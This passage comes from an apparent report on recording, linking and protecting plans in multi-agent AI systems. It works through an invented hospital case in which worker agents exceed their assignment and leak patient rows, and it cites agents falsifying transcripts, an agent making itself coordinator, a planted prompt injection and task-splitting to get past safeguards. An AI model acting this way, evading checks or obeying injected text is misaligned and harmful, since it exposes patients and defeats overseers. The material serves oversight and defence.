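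Suppose the hospital forbids agents to join data exported for different purposes without the data protection officer's approval. Its log records the agent, time, columns and number of rows for each export, but not the purpose. The log also shows that C joined the two files without approval, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether C broke the rule.

Two different histories fit this log. In one, A and B both exported their data for the dashboard, so C was allowed to join the two datasets. In the other, A exported the ages and postcodes to plan a patient transport service, and C found the file in shared storage and used it for the dashboard, which would break the rule. Even if the hospital added an entry for each of the million rows that C read, it couldn't tell which history was true. It could tell if each export had one more field, recording the task the export was for.

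If the hospital had five such rules and two of them depended on the purpose, an auditor could check compliance with at most three, however long the log was.

Nian and colleagues call this "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from what it means for a field to be required, but it is useful in practice. A hospital should first write down its rules, then list the fields each rule needs, and make sure the system records those fields before the job starts. If the system never records the purpose and nothing else reveals it, no later analysis can recover it.

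The record must include the purpose field, and the entry must be accurate. If an agent enters "dashboard" as the purpose of every export, the auditor can judge whether the rule was followed but may well judge wrongly. Software can detect an empty field much more easily than a false entry.

This method also cannot check the hospital's most important condition, that no patient may be identifiable. Nian and colleagues leave open how to check rules that depend on meaning, and their example, a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer, is almost the same as the hospital's. The hospital can turn part of its condition into something checkable, such as the minimum of ten patients per total, but somebody still has to judge whether the published data could identify a person.

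### Prose plans and structured plans

A plan can be a few paragraphs of prose or a structured document with fixed fields. Prose is easy to read and can hold reasons and exceptions, but it can read smoothly even when something essential is missing. In an invented example from the department's report, a chatbot asks a booking agent, in prose, to arrange a contractor's trip to a conference in Sydney. The request doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel, so the booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the request were a form, those two fields would be visibly empty, and the booking agent would stop and ask.

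Gaps of this kind seem to be common. The department's report cites a study by Cemri and colleagues in which miscoordination between agents accounted for roughly one in three multi-agent system failures. The causes included agents withholding information and failing to ask for clarification.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2025) add much more structure with *NormCode*, a language for plans that software can run directly. Every step specifies its output, the operation that produces it and that operation's inputs. The model that carries out a step receives only those inputs, so a reviewer can read the list to find out what information task 6 had access to. If the list contains the totals but not the patient rows, the rows were unavailable to that step.

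A plan in NormCode starts as a rough outline in near-natural language. The compiler, the software that turns the outline into a runnable plan, works in four phases:

1. It identifies the steps and their dependencies.
2. It gives each step a number, such as 1.3.2, and settles the order.
3. It attaches the tools, prompts and files that the steps need.
4. It produces the files that the system runs.

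People can review the plan between phases. The compiler also translates the formal plan back into plain English for experts who cannot read the notation. Because this translation comes from the plan that will run, it should be a better guide than a summary an agent writes separately. During the run, a person can pause before a numbered step, inspect its inputs and change them.

The main attraction for the hospital is that C and D could not have switched to patient rows by message alone. They would have had to change the inputs of task 6 in the plan, where the officer could see the change. Guan and colleagues have not shown this, though. NormCode can assign steps to different agents, but they say that real coordination between agents remains unexplored.

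The structure has drawbacks. A 10-line program can become a 30-line plan, the notation is dense, and manual edits can break dependencies in ways that are hard to diagnose. Guan and colleagues advise against using NormCode for jobs with only one or two model calls and see a stronger case for it from about five. They also consider the first phase, which turns natural language into a structured outline, the most fragile. In this phase, "no patient may be identifiable" could become "names removed". The compiler checks only the plan's structure, not its intent, so it would accept a well-formed plan to publish patient rows.

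The evidence that NormCode helps is thin. Guan and colleagues used it to run its own compiler, a plan of about 50 steps, and to add numbers of up to 150 digits without error. But the addition runs as ordinary Python code, so its accuracy is little evidence that people can understand such plans or find mistakes in them. They leave studies with expert users and comparisons with other methods to future work.

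Until someone makes those comparisons, a mixture of fixed fields and prose seems sensible. Inputs, outputs, recipients, permissions and approvals suit fixed fields, because software can check for blanks and a reviewer can compare versions line by line. The goal, the purpose of each task and the reasons for changes are better in prose.

### Do plans go stale, and are action logs enough?

A record that somebody has to update by hand can soon be wrong, as with the unmarked tasks in Claude Code's agent teams. An outdated plan can be worse than none, because an overseer who trusts it will misunderstand the work.

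Whether the record stays current depends largely on who writes the entries. If the software adds one whenever the orchestrator sends an assignment or an agent passes data to a new recipient, no one has to remember to update that part. NormCode largely avoids outdated records because the system runs from the plan itself. If a developer changes the plan partway through and resumes the run, the system by default repeats the steps whose definitions have changed and keeps the other valid results. Reasons and purposes are harder to keep current because only the agents or the people directing them can supply them.

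Most changes don't need an entry. C may try three ways of cleaning the dates, for example, and no overseer needs to know. The record has to change when the group alters the goal, a limit, who does a task, the data that passes between tasks, or who receives the result. D's request for patient rows clearly needs an entry.

Other developers might prefer to log every action instead of keeping a plan record. Nian and colleagues reply that a monitoring dashboard can record prompts and tool names but omit approvals, categories of data and the identity of the caller. Many logs have such gaps, but this does not rule out logging, because a complete trace would contain D's message to C about the postcodes, and a patient investigator might find it. Proposition 1 also applies to plan records, so one without a field for purpose is no better than a log that omits purpose.

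A more basic limitation of logs is that a missing entry is ambiguous. If the log doesn't show that C removed the postcodes, C may have skipped the step or the system may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues raise this problem for their own measure of lifecycle coverage and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Those markers are most useful alongside a plan that shows the reader which phases to expect.

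A plan record can also be much less intrusive than a full trace. It needs the names of the columns that A exported, but not the patients' ages or postcodes. The hospital could therefore restrict access to the full trace or delete it early, and keep the plan record for longer.

### A minimal record

For a job like the hospital's, a minimal record would keep:

- the goal in the requester's words, with its conditions, and the orchestrator's restatement;
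- the limits, and the people who can approve changes to them;
- for each task, the agent, the purpose, the permissions, the data it receives, the data it passes on and to whom, and the test of completion;
- every unchecked assumption that a task relies on, with its source;
- every change to the items above, with its author, time, reason and approval;
- the outputs that went into the final result, and who compared that result with the goal.

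The plan record would leave out the agents' reasoning text, the contents of the data and routine retries. These can stay in the trace, and the record can refer to them where they matter. A record of seven tasks would probably fit on two or three pages. A group of agents with hundreds of tasks would need software to fill in most of the fields, and the record would need a summary for people to read.

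The minimum a record should contain depends on the rules that apply to the job. A hospital with a rule about purposes has to record purposes, while a company that uses agents to tidy up its own code might not need to. The department's report suggests testing whether a record contains too little by asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why in a sample of finished jobs, then measuring how accurate they are, how long they take and which handovers they miss. If several reviewers at the hospital could not work out why C had produced patient rows, the missing information would be a good candidate for the next field to add to the record.

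## Connecting actions to the plan and protecting the record

Even a plan record with every necessary field may not explain the hospital's leak if nothing connects its entries to the actions in the trace. The record might show that task 5 should produce totals per clinic, while the trace shows that an agent read two tables and wrote a third. A reviewer would have to guess that those actions were part of task 5. Someone might also have edited the record or the trace since the job ended.

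### Identities, task numbers and parent links

Each agent needs its own identity. If all four worker agents log in to the appointment system through one shared account, the system's log shows the same name beside every export. But separate identities are not enough, because worker agent C does tasks 3, 4 and 5. An entry showing that C read the cleaned tables could relate to either the missed-appointment rates or the join. The software therefore has to attach a task number to each assignment and copy that number onto every resulting tool call and message.

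Each entry also needs a link to its parent, the entry that gave rise to it. For the hospital's task 5, the linked entries might look like this:

| Entry | Parent | Who acted | Task and plan version | What happened | Also prompted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Operations manager | none | Set the goal | |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | none | Divided the job into tasks | |
| 3 | 2 | Orchestrator | 5, version 1 | Assigned the join to C | |
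| 4 | 3 | C | 5, version 1 | Joined the tables | |
| 5 | 3 | C | 5, version 2 | Sent patient rows to D | D's message of 14:10 |

A reviewer can trace the delegation chain by following the parents from entry 5 through entries 3 and 2 to the manager's request. D's message isn't on that path because D never assigned C anything. Without the last column, C would appear to have sent the patient rows on the orchestrator's instructions.

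These identifiers are only claims unless the software checks them. Nian and colleagues argue that responsibility cannot be attributed in a system whose agents do not authenticate themselves to each other. They discuss a proposal for signed tokens that show who authorised an agent, but note that the tokens cover only the moment of authorisation, not what the agent does afterwards.

A reviewer also has to combine the entries from different agents' logs. *Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas, 2025) assumes that no component can observe the whole run. In its design, each agent has a log manager that records the messages the agent sends and receives and any change in its state, such as from executing to suspended. To reconstruct the run up to a given time, a reviewer opens the orchestrator's log, finds the agents it called, opens their logs, and repeats the process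 for any agents they called. Each retry counts as a new call, so three attempts at the join would appear as three entries.

The method depends on the agents' clocks agreeing. If they can differ by two seconds, a reviewer who reads the orchestrator's log up to 14:10 has to read the workers' logs up to two seconds past 14:10. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell from the reconstruction, for example, what D was doing when C finished the join. Biswas presents the design without testing it.

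### What OpenTelemetry records

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about running software. Its traces consist of spans. Each span describes one operation and has a name, a start and end time and usually a link to a parent span. The database company Greptime (2026) points out that traditional tracing has spans for web requests and database queries but none for calling an agent. OpenTelemetry is therefore developing conventions for AI systems.

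OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one kind of span for creating an agent and another for calling it. The span for a call can include the agent's name, identifier and version, and an identifier for the conversation. Software has to supply most of these only when they are available, so two worker agents could be indistinguishable in a trace that follows the conventions. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, tells its customers to give each agent in a multi-agent workflow a unique name and to put the conversation identifier on every span.

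TruLens' *Semantic Conventions* shows such a trace for one turn by Cursor, a programming assistant. The trace has a root span, with spans for the agent, the model call and each tool call beneath it. A similar trace for the hospital would show that the orchestrator called C, which then called the tool that joins tables.

It might not show what the orchestrator asked C to do. The text of an assignment is normally in the messages to the model, and recording those messages is optional because they are likely to contain sensitive information. With the default settings, the hospital could know that the orchestrator called C at 09:20 but not whether it asked for totals or patient rows.

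The attributes in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* include a workflow's name and a tool call's identifier, arguments and result, but none is for a task, an assignment or a dependency between tasks. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the agent operations now include one called "plan". A span for this operation presumably shows that an agent planned, and when, but the tasks themselves would still have to go into custom fields or the recorded text. PlexusOne's *OpenTelemetry Semantic Conventions for Agentic AI* is one attempt to fill this gap. Its software records who started a workflow and tracks tasks automatically, but the project is not part of the standard.

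OpenTelemetry does not capture task decomposition. Its nested spans record how the work ran, which may differ from how the orchestrator divided it, and a task that no agent started leaves no span. A hospital should probably add its own fields for the task number and plan version, but other organisations' tools would not be able to interpret them.

The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang, they moved to a separate repository in June 2026, still have "Development" status, and had no official release as of 21 August. A developer who adopts them now has to record which version the trace follows, or a reviewer may misread the fields.

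### How W3C PROV represents a plan

PROV is a standard, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 2013, for describing where things came from. It predates today's AI agents, but it can represent a plan. PROV describes entities (such as files), activities that use and produce them, and "agents", which in PROV are any people, organisations or software with some responsibility for an activity.

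PROV treats a plan as an entity that represents a set of steps intended to achieve a goal. When a description links an activity to the agent responsible for it, the link can also name the plan the agent adopted. For the hospital's join, the description would be roughly:

- The join used the two cleaned tables and generated a joined table.
- C was responsible for the join, under version 1 of the plan.
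- C acted on behalf of the orchestrator, which acted on behalf of the operations manager.
- Version 2 of the plan is a revision of version 1.

PROV is closer to a plan record than OpenTelemetry's spans are, since it gives the plan its own history and an explicit link to the work. But PROV does not prescribe what a plan contains, which could be anything from a task graph to a scanned handwritten page. It also links work only to the plan as a whole, not to individual tasks. P-Plan, an extension of PROV that Garijo and Gil proposed in 2012, represents task decomposition by adding individual steps, their order, and a link from each activity to its step.

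| What a reviewer needs | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | W3C PROV |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Agent's name, identifier and version, if available | Agent linked to the activity |
| What the agent did | Operation, times and tool calls | Activity, with what it used and produced |
| Who gave it the work | Parent span | "Acted on behalf of" link |
| Which plan applied | No standard field | Plan named in the link between agent and activity |
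| Which task it belonged to | No standard field | Only with an extension such as P-Plan |

Spans and PROV could be used together. Spans suit software that has to record thousands of events as they happen, and a program could translate the important ones into PROV after the job. The program could only translate what the spans contain, so the hospital would still need its custom field for the task number. The link to a plan also shows only which plan C was working under, so C could depart from version 1 while every link remained correct.

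### Attribution completeness

To measure how well the links survive, Nian and colleagues define attribution completeness:

attribution completeness = actions with a full delegation chain ÷ all actions that matter to policy

The actions that matter include tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and handoffs. A chain with any link missing does not count.

Suppose the hospital's job involved 40 such actions, and 34 have full chains. Attribution completeness is 34 ÷ 40, or 85%. If the six broken chains were spread across tasks 1 to 6, one in each, the hospital could still establish who was behind the publication. If all six belong to task 7, the publishing task, that task scores 0% and every other task scores 100%. The overall figure is still 85%, but nobody can show who authorised the step that sent patient data outside the hospital.

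The paper's companion measure, the average length of the recovered chain, would not reveal the problem. Suppose a full chain has three members (the worker agent, the orchestrator and the manager) and the log records only D for the six publishing actions. The average is then (34 × 3 + 6 × 1) ÷ 40 = 2.7, which is 90% of the maximum and looks even better than 85%. It would be more useful to report the score for each task and to require full chains wherever data leaves the organisation.

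The denominator can also mislead if it leaves out actions that the log missed. If D's six actions never reached the log, an auditor who counted only logged actions would get 34 out of 34. The hospital would need an independent count of actions, such as its web server's list of uploads.

A score can be perfect even when the chain omits an agent that influenced the outcome. C's transfer of patient rows has a full chain back to the manager, but that chain leaves out D, who asked for the rows. Nian and colleagues recognise that when several agents jointly cause an outcome, the auditor has to recover a network of influences instead of a single line. This is harder, partly because somebody has to decide which of the messages C read affected what it did.

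### Linking an approval to its effect

An approval in the plan record shows that a person made a decision, but not that the system carried it out. Suppose the data protection officer discovers the leak and approves two corrections, removing the postcodes and withdrawing the supplier's access. If the software removes the postcodes but fails to withdraw the access, the record will show both approvals while the supplier can still open the dashboard.

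*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu et al., 2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers required a system to meet two conditions. After a rejection, the forbidden effect must never occur, even if it is later reversed. After an approval, the system must complete, within a set limit, every action that is still permitted and possible. The researchers looked for failures in the model that chooses the action, the software that runs the agent, and the workflow that connects the decision to its effect.

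To test the models, the researchers built 100 customer service cases with retail tools. They ran each case twice from the same starting state, once with an approval and once with a rejection, using GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. They checked the results, such as whether an order had been cancelled, in the shop's records rather than relying on the agent's account. None of the 300 rejected actions took effect, but seven of the 300 approved actions remained unfinished. In one, the agent cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the person had already approved. In another, the agent stopped to disclose a price difference, so not all seven were plain mistakes.

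In another test, the researchers gave the models a ledger of what the person had approved and what the agent had finished. GPT-6.1-Sol completed all 150 runs with the ledger and 142 of 150 without it on the same tasks. However, the test used only 30 different tasks, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The software around the model lost far more approvals. In Google's Agent Development Kit, when a person approved two cancellations in a combined reply, only one went ahead. This happened in all three tasks tested, with all three models, and never when the replies came separately. CrewAI, another toolkit for building agents, recorded approvals correctly but omitted 336 of 672 approved effects because it failed to restart the approved step after a pause. After the researchers repaired its scheduling, all 672 went through.

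An approval could also stay in effect after its conditions no longer held. In tests with Agno, another toolkit, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. A second payment then changed the balance before the transfer ran. The transfer still went ahead in all four such runs with each model. Similarly, nothing in the hospital checked whether the officer's approval still applied when D came to publish.

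Delegating approved work to a specialist agent also caused some of it to go undone. This happened in seven runs with Claude Haiku, one with DeepSeek and none of 16 with GPT-6.1-Sol. The set-up differed between models, so these figures are a poor basis for ranking them.

Deng and colleagues chose 100 public workflow designs to test from n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. Of the 59 in which they could fairly compare approval with rejection, four carried out the protected action after a person pressed "Reject". Three never checked the decision before sending a customer a reply, queuing a video or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four would pass an inspection that checked only whether an approval step existed.

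These results show that a recorded decision is weak evidence of what happened next. The rates do not measure how often deployed systems fail, because the researchers chose risky cases, repeated many of them, and ran everything in copies or with intercepted services. In the plan record, each approval should name the exact action, the plan version and any conditions, and stay open until the record identifies the resulting effect. The publishing tool should check the version and conditions again just before it acts.

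### Four levels of integrity and a worked hash chain

None of these links help if somebody can rewrite them unnoticed. Of the earlier approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. The paper distinguishes four levels:

| Level | Protection | What an employee with access to the log might still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Change any entry |
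| 1 | Append-only: nobody can delete or reorder entries | Alter the text of an entry, which nothing ties down cryptographically |
| 2 | Hash-chained: each entry depends on the one before | Rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it |
| 3 | Signed: a digital signature covers the entries | Very little without the signing key |

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and finding another text with the same one is practically impossible. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint. If *H* is the hash function and + means "joined to", three entries give:

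- *h*₁ = *H*(entry 1)
- *h*₂ = *H*(entry 2 + *h*₁)
- *h*₃ = *H*(entry 3 + *h*₂)

Suppose an employee changes entry 2 from "patient rows" to "totals" after the patients complain. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:20: orchestrator assigns task 5 to C, totals only | a41c | a41c |
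| 2 | 14:10: D asks C for patient rows | 7be0 | 19d5 |
| 3 | 14:12: C sends patient rows to D | c302 | 5f88 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 19d5 for entry 2 but sees 7be0 in the log, and so knows that something has changed. The employee could replace 7be0 with 19d5, but then entry 3 would fail the check, because its stored fingerprint was calculated from the old value. The employee could replace that fingerprint too, which would make the whole chain consistent.

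The auditor can catch this only with a copy of the original c302 stored elsewhere. For example, the hospital's software could send the latest fingerprint to the data protection officer every evening. The auditor would also need this copy to detect that somebody had deleted entry 3, because the two remaining entries form a valid chain by themselves.

A digital signature is another solution. The software signs entries with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without relying on the hospital's system. The employee can recalculate fingerprints but cannot produce a new signature. This works only if neither the agents nor the people who can edit the log have access to the private key.

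The protection also has to be in place from the start. If the hospital signs its log on Friday, the signature cannot show whether somebody changed an entry on Wednesday. Nian and colleagues likewise note that later signing covers only the period after the signature.

### Who writes the entry

A hash chain detects later edits, but it can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If C writes its own log and enters "C sends totals to D" while sending patient rows, the chain will preserve the false entry. This risk is real, since agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified transcripts.

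The choice of which component captures the event therefore matters. A program between C and the file store can record the file C sent, including its columns and number of rows, whatever C writes about it. But the program cannot detect why C sent the file, so a purpose entered to satisfy Proposition 1 could still be false. A careful record would label each field with its source, for example "captured by the file store" or "stated by C".

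Such a program also has access only to the actions that pass through it. When Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, they found an add-on that contained instructions for the agent to modify its long-term memory file. If an orchestrator keeps its plan in a file like that, the plan can change while the log of tool calls remains intact, so the file needs the same protection as the log.

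### What protection costs, and what survives without logs

The paper's figure for the overhead of protection comes from Aegis, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call runs, Aegis extracts the text from the call, scans it for signs of risk, and compares it with the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a hash-chained, signed record, which puts it at level 3.

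The researchers timed 1,000 consecutive calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 for 99%. A model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so the delay is negligible. It would add about a third of a second in total to the hospital's 40 actions. The timing covered extraction, the round trip to the Aegis server, classification and the policy check. The paper's breakdown does not list hashing and signing separately, so their share of the delay is unclear. A call held for human review would take much longer.

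In small tests, Aegis also blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It records the agent and session behind each call, but not the full delegation chain. The experiment suggests that protecting entries adds little overhead, but the hospital would still have to build the links from C's actions back to the manager.

The other experiment tests what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone and only the agents' final text remains. The method, implicit execution tracing, must be running before anything goes wrong. As each agent writes, the software slightly biases its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor who has the keys can measure this statistical bias. A program moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against the keys, and looks for points where the best match changes from one agent to another.

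The researchers tested the method on groups of four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree. It attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. The passages it identified overlapped with the true ones by 81% to 84%, and it recovered their order with a similarity score of 0.91 to 0.95. When the researchers removed every agent identifier, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 24%. The comparison methods reached 4% at best.

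Even at its most accurate, this method can identify who wrote a text but cannot recover the plan. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot reconstruct which agents communicated with each other, check whether anyone broke a rule, or repair an altered record. In the hospital, it might show that D wrote the text on the dashboard but would not recover D's request to C for the patient rows.

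## Whether any component should hold the full plan

Even if a plan record is complete, linked to every action and protected from tampering, the hospital must still decide who can see all of it. An agent that coordinates the work and an overseer who judges it need different things from a plan, so the orchestrator is not necessarily the right candidate just because it wrote the plan.

Worker agent C can join the tables if it knows its inputs, its limits and who receives the result. It doesn't need to know how A queried the appointment system. The data protection officer has little need to know how C cleans dates, but has to see the two exports, the join and the supplier together. A coordinator also has to be able to change the plan, whereas an overseer's copy is much less useful if the agents it describes can change it unnoticed.

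There are four basic arrangements. In the table, an "outside record" is a plan record in a store that none of the agents controls.

| Arrangement | How the agents coordinate | Who could notice harm from a combination of tasks | What an attacker learns by taking over one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One orchestrator holds the whole plan | The orchestrator gives each agent its part | The orchestrator, and anyone who reads its copy | The whole plan if the agent is the orchestrator, otherwise one part |
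| Every agent holds the whole plan | Each agent finds its part in its own copy | Any agent | The whole plan |
| Agents hold parts, and an outside record holds the whole | Agents get their own parts and what they need to know about related tasks | An overseer who reads the record | One part, unless the agent can read more of the record |
| Nobody holds the whole plan | Agents exchange messages or react to each other's work | Nobody, until somebody assembles the pieces | One part |

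Real systems mix these arrangements. Anthropic's research system is close to the first, while Magentic-One has an orchestrator and also gives every agent a copy of the plan. The C compiler project had no overall plan.

### Coordinating without a full holder

Groups can coordinate without any member knowing the whole plan. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) shows this with SharedPlans, a formal model intended as a specification for designing computer agents. In the paper's main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Both have to know how they will make the dessert, but only Kate needs a recipe for the appetizer. Dan just has to believe that she has one and can carry it out.

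In the model, a recipe is a set of actions that amount to doing a task if the agents meet certain constraints. Each action can have a recipe of its own, so a complete plan forms a tree that ends in actions an agent can perform directly. Suppose agent G does one task for the group. In a simplified form, a full SharedPlan requires that:

- for G, there is a recipe *R* such that G has a full plan to do the task using *R*;
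- for the group, all members believe that there is some recipe *R* such that G can do the task using *R* and has a full plan to do so.

The difference is in the position of "there is". G has a particular recipe, while the other members believe that there is a recipe but may not know what it is. If this holds for every task, the plan can be complete even though no member knows the whole tree. In the hospital, A, B and D could correctly believe that C has a way to join the tables, while only C knows that its method keeps one row per patient.

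Under this arrangement, agents miss some conflicts. Suppose Kate wants to use all the mushrooms in the kitchen for her appetizer. She also wants Dan's lasagna to succeed, but she doesn't know that his recipe needs mushrooms. Grosz and Kraus say that agents could be sure of catching every such conflict only by working out every way the others might do their tasks, or by constantly telling each other everything. Neither seems practical. If 16 agents each changed their plans ten times and told the other 15 about every change, they would send 2,400 messages.

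Grosz and Kraus let designers choose what to share, and expect them to share more where an unforeseen conflict would cause serious problems. For example, a recipe could list the resources that other agents might also need. In the hospital, this would mean sharing the columns each task uses and the recipient of its output, but not the method.

Even a component that holds the full plan rarely has a finished one. Grosz and Kraus expect most groups to complete their plan only after carrying out some of it. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, makes a similar point about individuals, who lack the knowledge and mental capacity to settle every detail in advance. The "full plan" can therefore only mean everything the group has decided so far.

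Bratman's main question is what it takes for people to share an intention, such as an intention to travel to Boston together. He gives five conditions that are jointly sufficient:

1. Each person intends that they travel together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly because of the other's intention.
3. Each intends that their sub-plans will mesh and that they will respond to one another along the way.
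4. Each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does, other things being equal.
5. All this is largely out in the open.

Sub-plans mesh if they can all be carried out together. Two travellers can have different reasons for the trip and different ways of getting to the airport, and neither has to know every detail of the other's arrangements. However, Bratman sets aside the complications of larger groups, and his examples are mostly partnerships of equals, whereas a worker agent takes assignments from an orchestrator.

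*Massively Shared Agency* (Shapiro, 2011) extends Bratman's approach to large groups and to people who take orders. In Shapiro's example, Abel pays Baker to scrape the old paint off a house and Charlie to apply the new coat. Neither cares whether the house gets painted. Shapiro argues that they still paint it together, because both follow a plan that Abel designed for them. They only have to accept the plan, which means doing their own parts and letting others do theirs. They don't have to know everything in it, but it has to be "publicly accessible", meaning that each participant must be able to find out about their own part and the parts of people they are likely to deal with.

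Baker and Charlie resemble worker agents with narrow assignments. If Charlie quit halfway through, Baker would not tell Abel, since Baker gets paid either way. A worker agent that knows only its own task may likewise have no reason to report that the whole job is going wrong. Grosz and Kraus's model requires more commitment. In it, Kate intends that Dan be able to make his lasagna, so she leaves him the only lasagna pan. In a multi-agent AI system, the equivalent is to put the shared goal and its conditions in every assignment, even when the agent gets only part of the plan.

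These theories describe beliefs and intentions, and it is unclear to what extent AI models have either. Their conclusions about who needs which information are easier to apply to AI systems.

The opposite approach is for every agent to plan the whole job. *Planning for Collective Agency* (Butterfill, 2016) calls this "parallel planning" and contrasts it with Bratman's account, in which people's plans take account of one another's plans. Two people carrying a table through a doorway might each work out both people's movements. This approach is more likely to fail with more agents and longer jobs. If the hospital's five agents each planned all seven tasks, their work would fit together only if the five plans matched. The orchestrator could instead send every agent the same plan, but then each change would have to reach all of them before any agent acted on an old copy.

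### Plans that mesh can still cause harm

This suggests that a group can coordinate well without any component holding the full plan, but coordination requires less than oversight does. The hospital sub-plans fit together perfectly, since C produces the patient rows that D's filters need and the supplier gets a working dashboard.

Dan would discover the conflict over mushrooms when he started on the lasagna and found none. In the hospital, no agent would discover the leak this way, because it doesn't stop any of them from finishing its task. Checking their plans against each other wouldn't help either, because the conflict is between what the agents are doing and what the data protection officer approved.

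Shapiro also gives a cooking example of this. One cook plans to deglaze a pan with water, but the other secretly fills the measuring cup with wine. They still cook dinner, but not in the way the first cook planned. The first cook could have prevented this only by knowing about the switch. The officer also needs to know about such changes to prevent them, but is not there to see them and depends on a record.

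### The case for a full holder

Suppose the hospital divides the review among several people, and each sees three of the seven tasks, chosen at random. Of the 35 possible sets of three tasks, five include both exports, because any of the other five tasks can be the third. Each reviewer therefore has a one in seven chance of seeing both exports. In general, a reviewer who sees *k* of *n* tasks will see a given pair with probability *k*(*k* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

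The chance is lower still if the reviewer also has to see the publishing task to understand the danger.

| Tasks shown, out of seven | Chance of seeing both exports | Chance of seeing both exports and the publication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 5 | 48% | 29% |
| 6 | 71% | 57% |
| 7 | 100% | 100% |

Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. If five people each read three of the plan's seven tasks, chosen at random, they read 15 task descriptions in total, more than twice the number in the plan, but there is still a 46% chance that none of them sees both exports. One person who reads all seven will see both, but might still miss the problem.

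Organisations don't usually assign reviews at random. If one department always reviews age data and another always reviews appointment data, no reviewer sees both exports. Attackers can exploit this. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that attackers had got its model to help with an espionage campaign by splitting the work into tasks that looked harmless.

Automatic checks have the same limitation. Nian and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids calls to an outside network after an agent accesses a certain class of data, unless the data has been sanitised. A program that checks only D's upload can't apply this rule, because the access happened in A's task. It needs information from both tasks, though not necessarily the whole plan.

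Another argument for having one component hold the full plan is that it could keep the work coherent. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, agents often lose track of the system's overall objective, and one remedy is an agent that keeps the others on task. In a similar human example from Shapiro, friends sailing to Nova Scotia coordinate badly in storms and lose time deciding whether to stop in Maine because nobody minds either way. For their next trip they appoint a captain, whose orders settle these questions without negotiation. A captain has to know how the jobs on the boat fit together, but not how each sailor ties a knot. Similarly, an orchestrator could keep the work coherent by using the task graph and the conditions on the goal, without knowing the details of each task.

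A component that holds the full plan also gives overseers one place to ask questions and intervene. If the officer wants to know why the dashboard needs postcodes, they can ask the orchestrator. Without such a component, they might have to question every agent and piece together the answers.

The orchestrator's answer may be wrong, though, and an orchestrator that holds the plan may still be unable to stop the work. In 2025, Anthropic's lead agent held its plan but could not steer worker agents while they were running. To stop the publication reliably, the officer needs software that can withdraw D's permission to publish without relying on the orchestrator.

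### The case against

An agent that holds the whole plan is a single point of failure. When the hospital's orchestrator turned "no patient may be identifiable" into "names removed", the error affected every later task. If the orchestrator stops working, the other agents may be unable to determine what to do next. In Shapiro's account of authority, powers in a lasting organisation belong to an office rather than a particular person, so a new captain can take over when the old one leaves. A new orchestrator could take over in the same way, but only if the plan is stored outside the old one.

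Deliberate attacks are harder to deal with. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, file or message, and an agent follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose an attacker adds a note to the appointment system instructing any AI model that reads it to send the full table to an outside address. If B obeys, the damage is limited to what B can read and send, but an orchestrator that obeys can give new assignments to all four worker agents.

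Confidentiality is a stronger reason not to give every agent the plan. The hospital's plan contains no patient records, but it names the supplier and could reveal, for example, that the dashboard will help managers decide which clinic to close. With five copies, this information could leak from five places. The department considers the spread of sensitive data between agents one of the main ways multi-agent systems fail.

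Another objection to giving one model the full plan is that an agent knowing the goal, the limits, the checks and when a person reviews the work would be well placed to get around the checks if it tried. It makes sense to keep at least the details of the checks from the agents, since no worker agent needs them to compute a missed-appointment rate.

Splitting knowledge of the plan among agents offers less protection than one would expect from the number of agents. The department warns that agents built on the same model tend to share blind spots, so five agents might all make the same mistake. Agents that can message each other can also reconstruct the full plan, and in the Hugging Face incident one agent appointed itself coordinator.

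Context limits are the weakest of these objections, because a plan is much shorter than the history of the job. A plan with thousands of tasks might still not fit, but an orchestrator could then hold the upper levels and look up the rest.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted data

Developers can reduce the danger of a compromised planner by preventing it from reading anything an attacker could have written. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues describe such a design, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the work between two models and a program:

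1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, which the design trusts, and writes the plan as a short computer program. It never sees the contents of the emails, files or web pages that the plan will use.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted material and extracts the values the plan needs, such as a date or a name. It cannot call tools.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the plan, keeps track of where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the operator's security policies.

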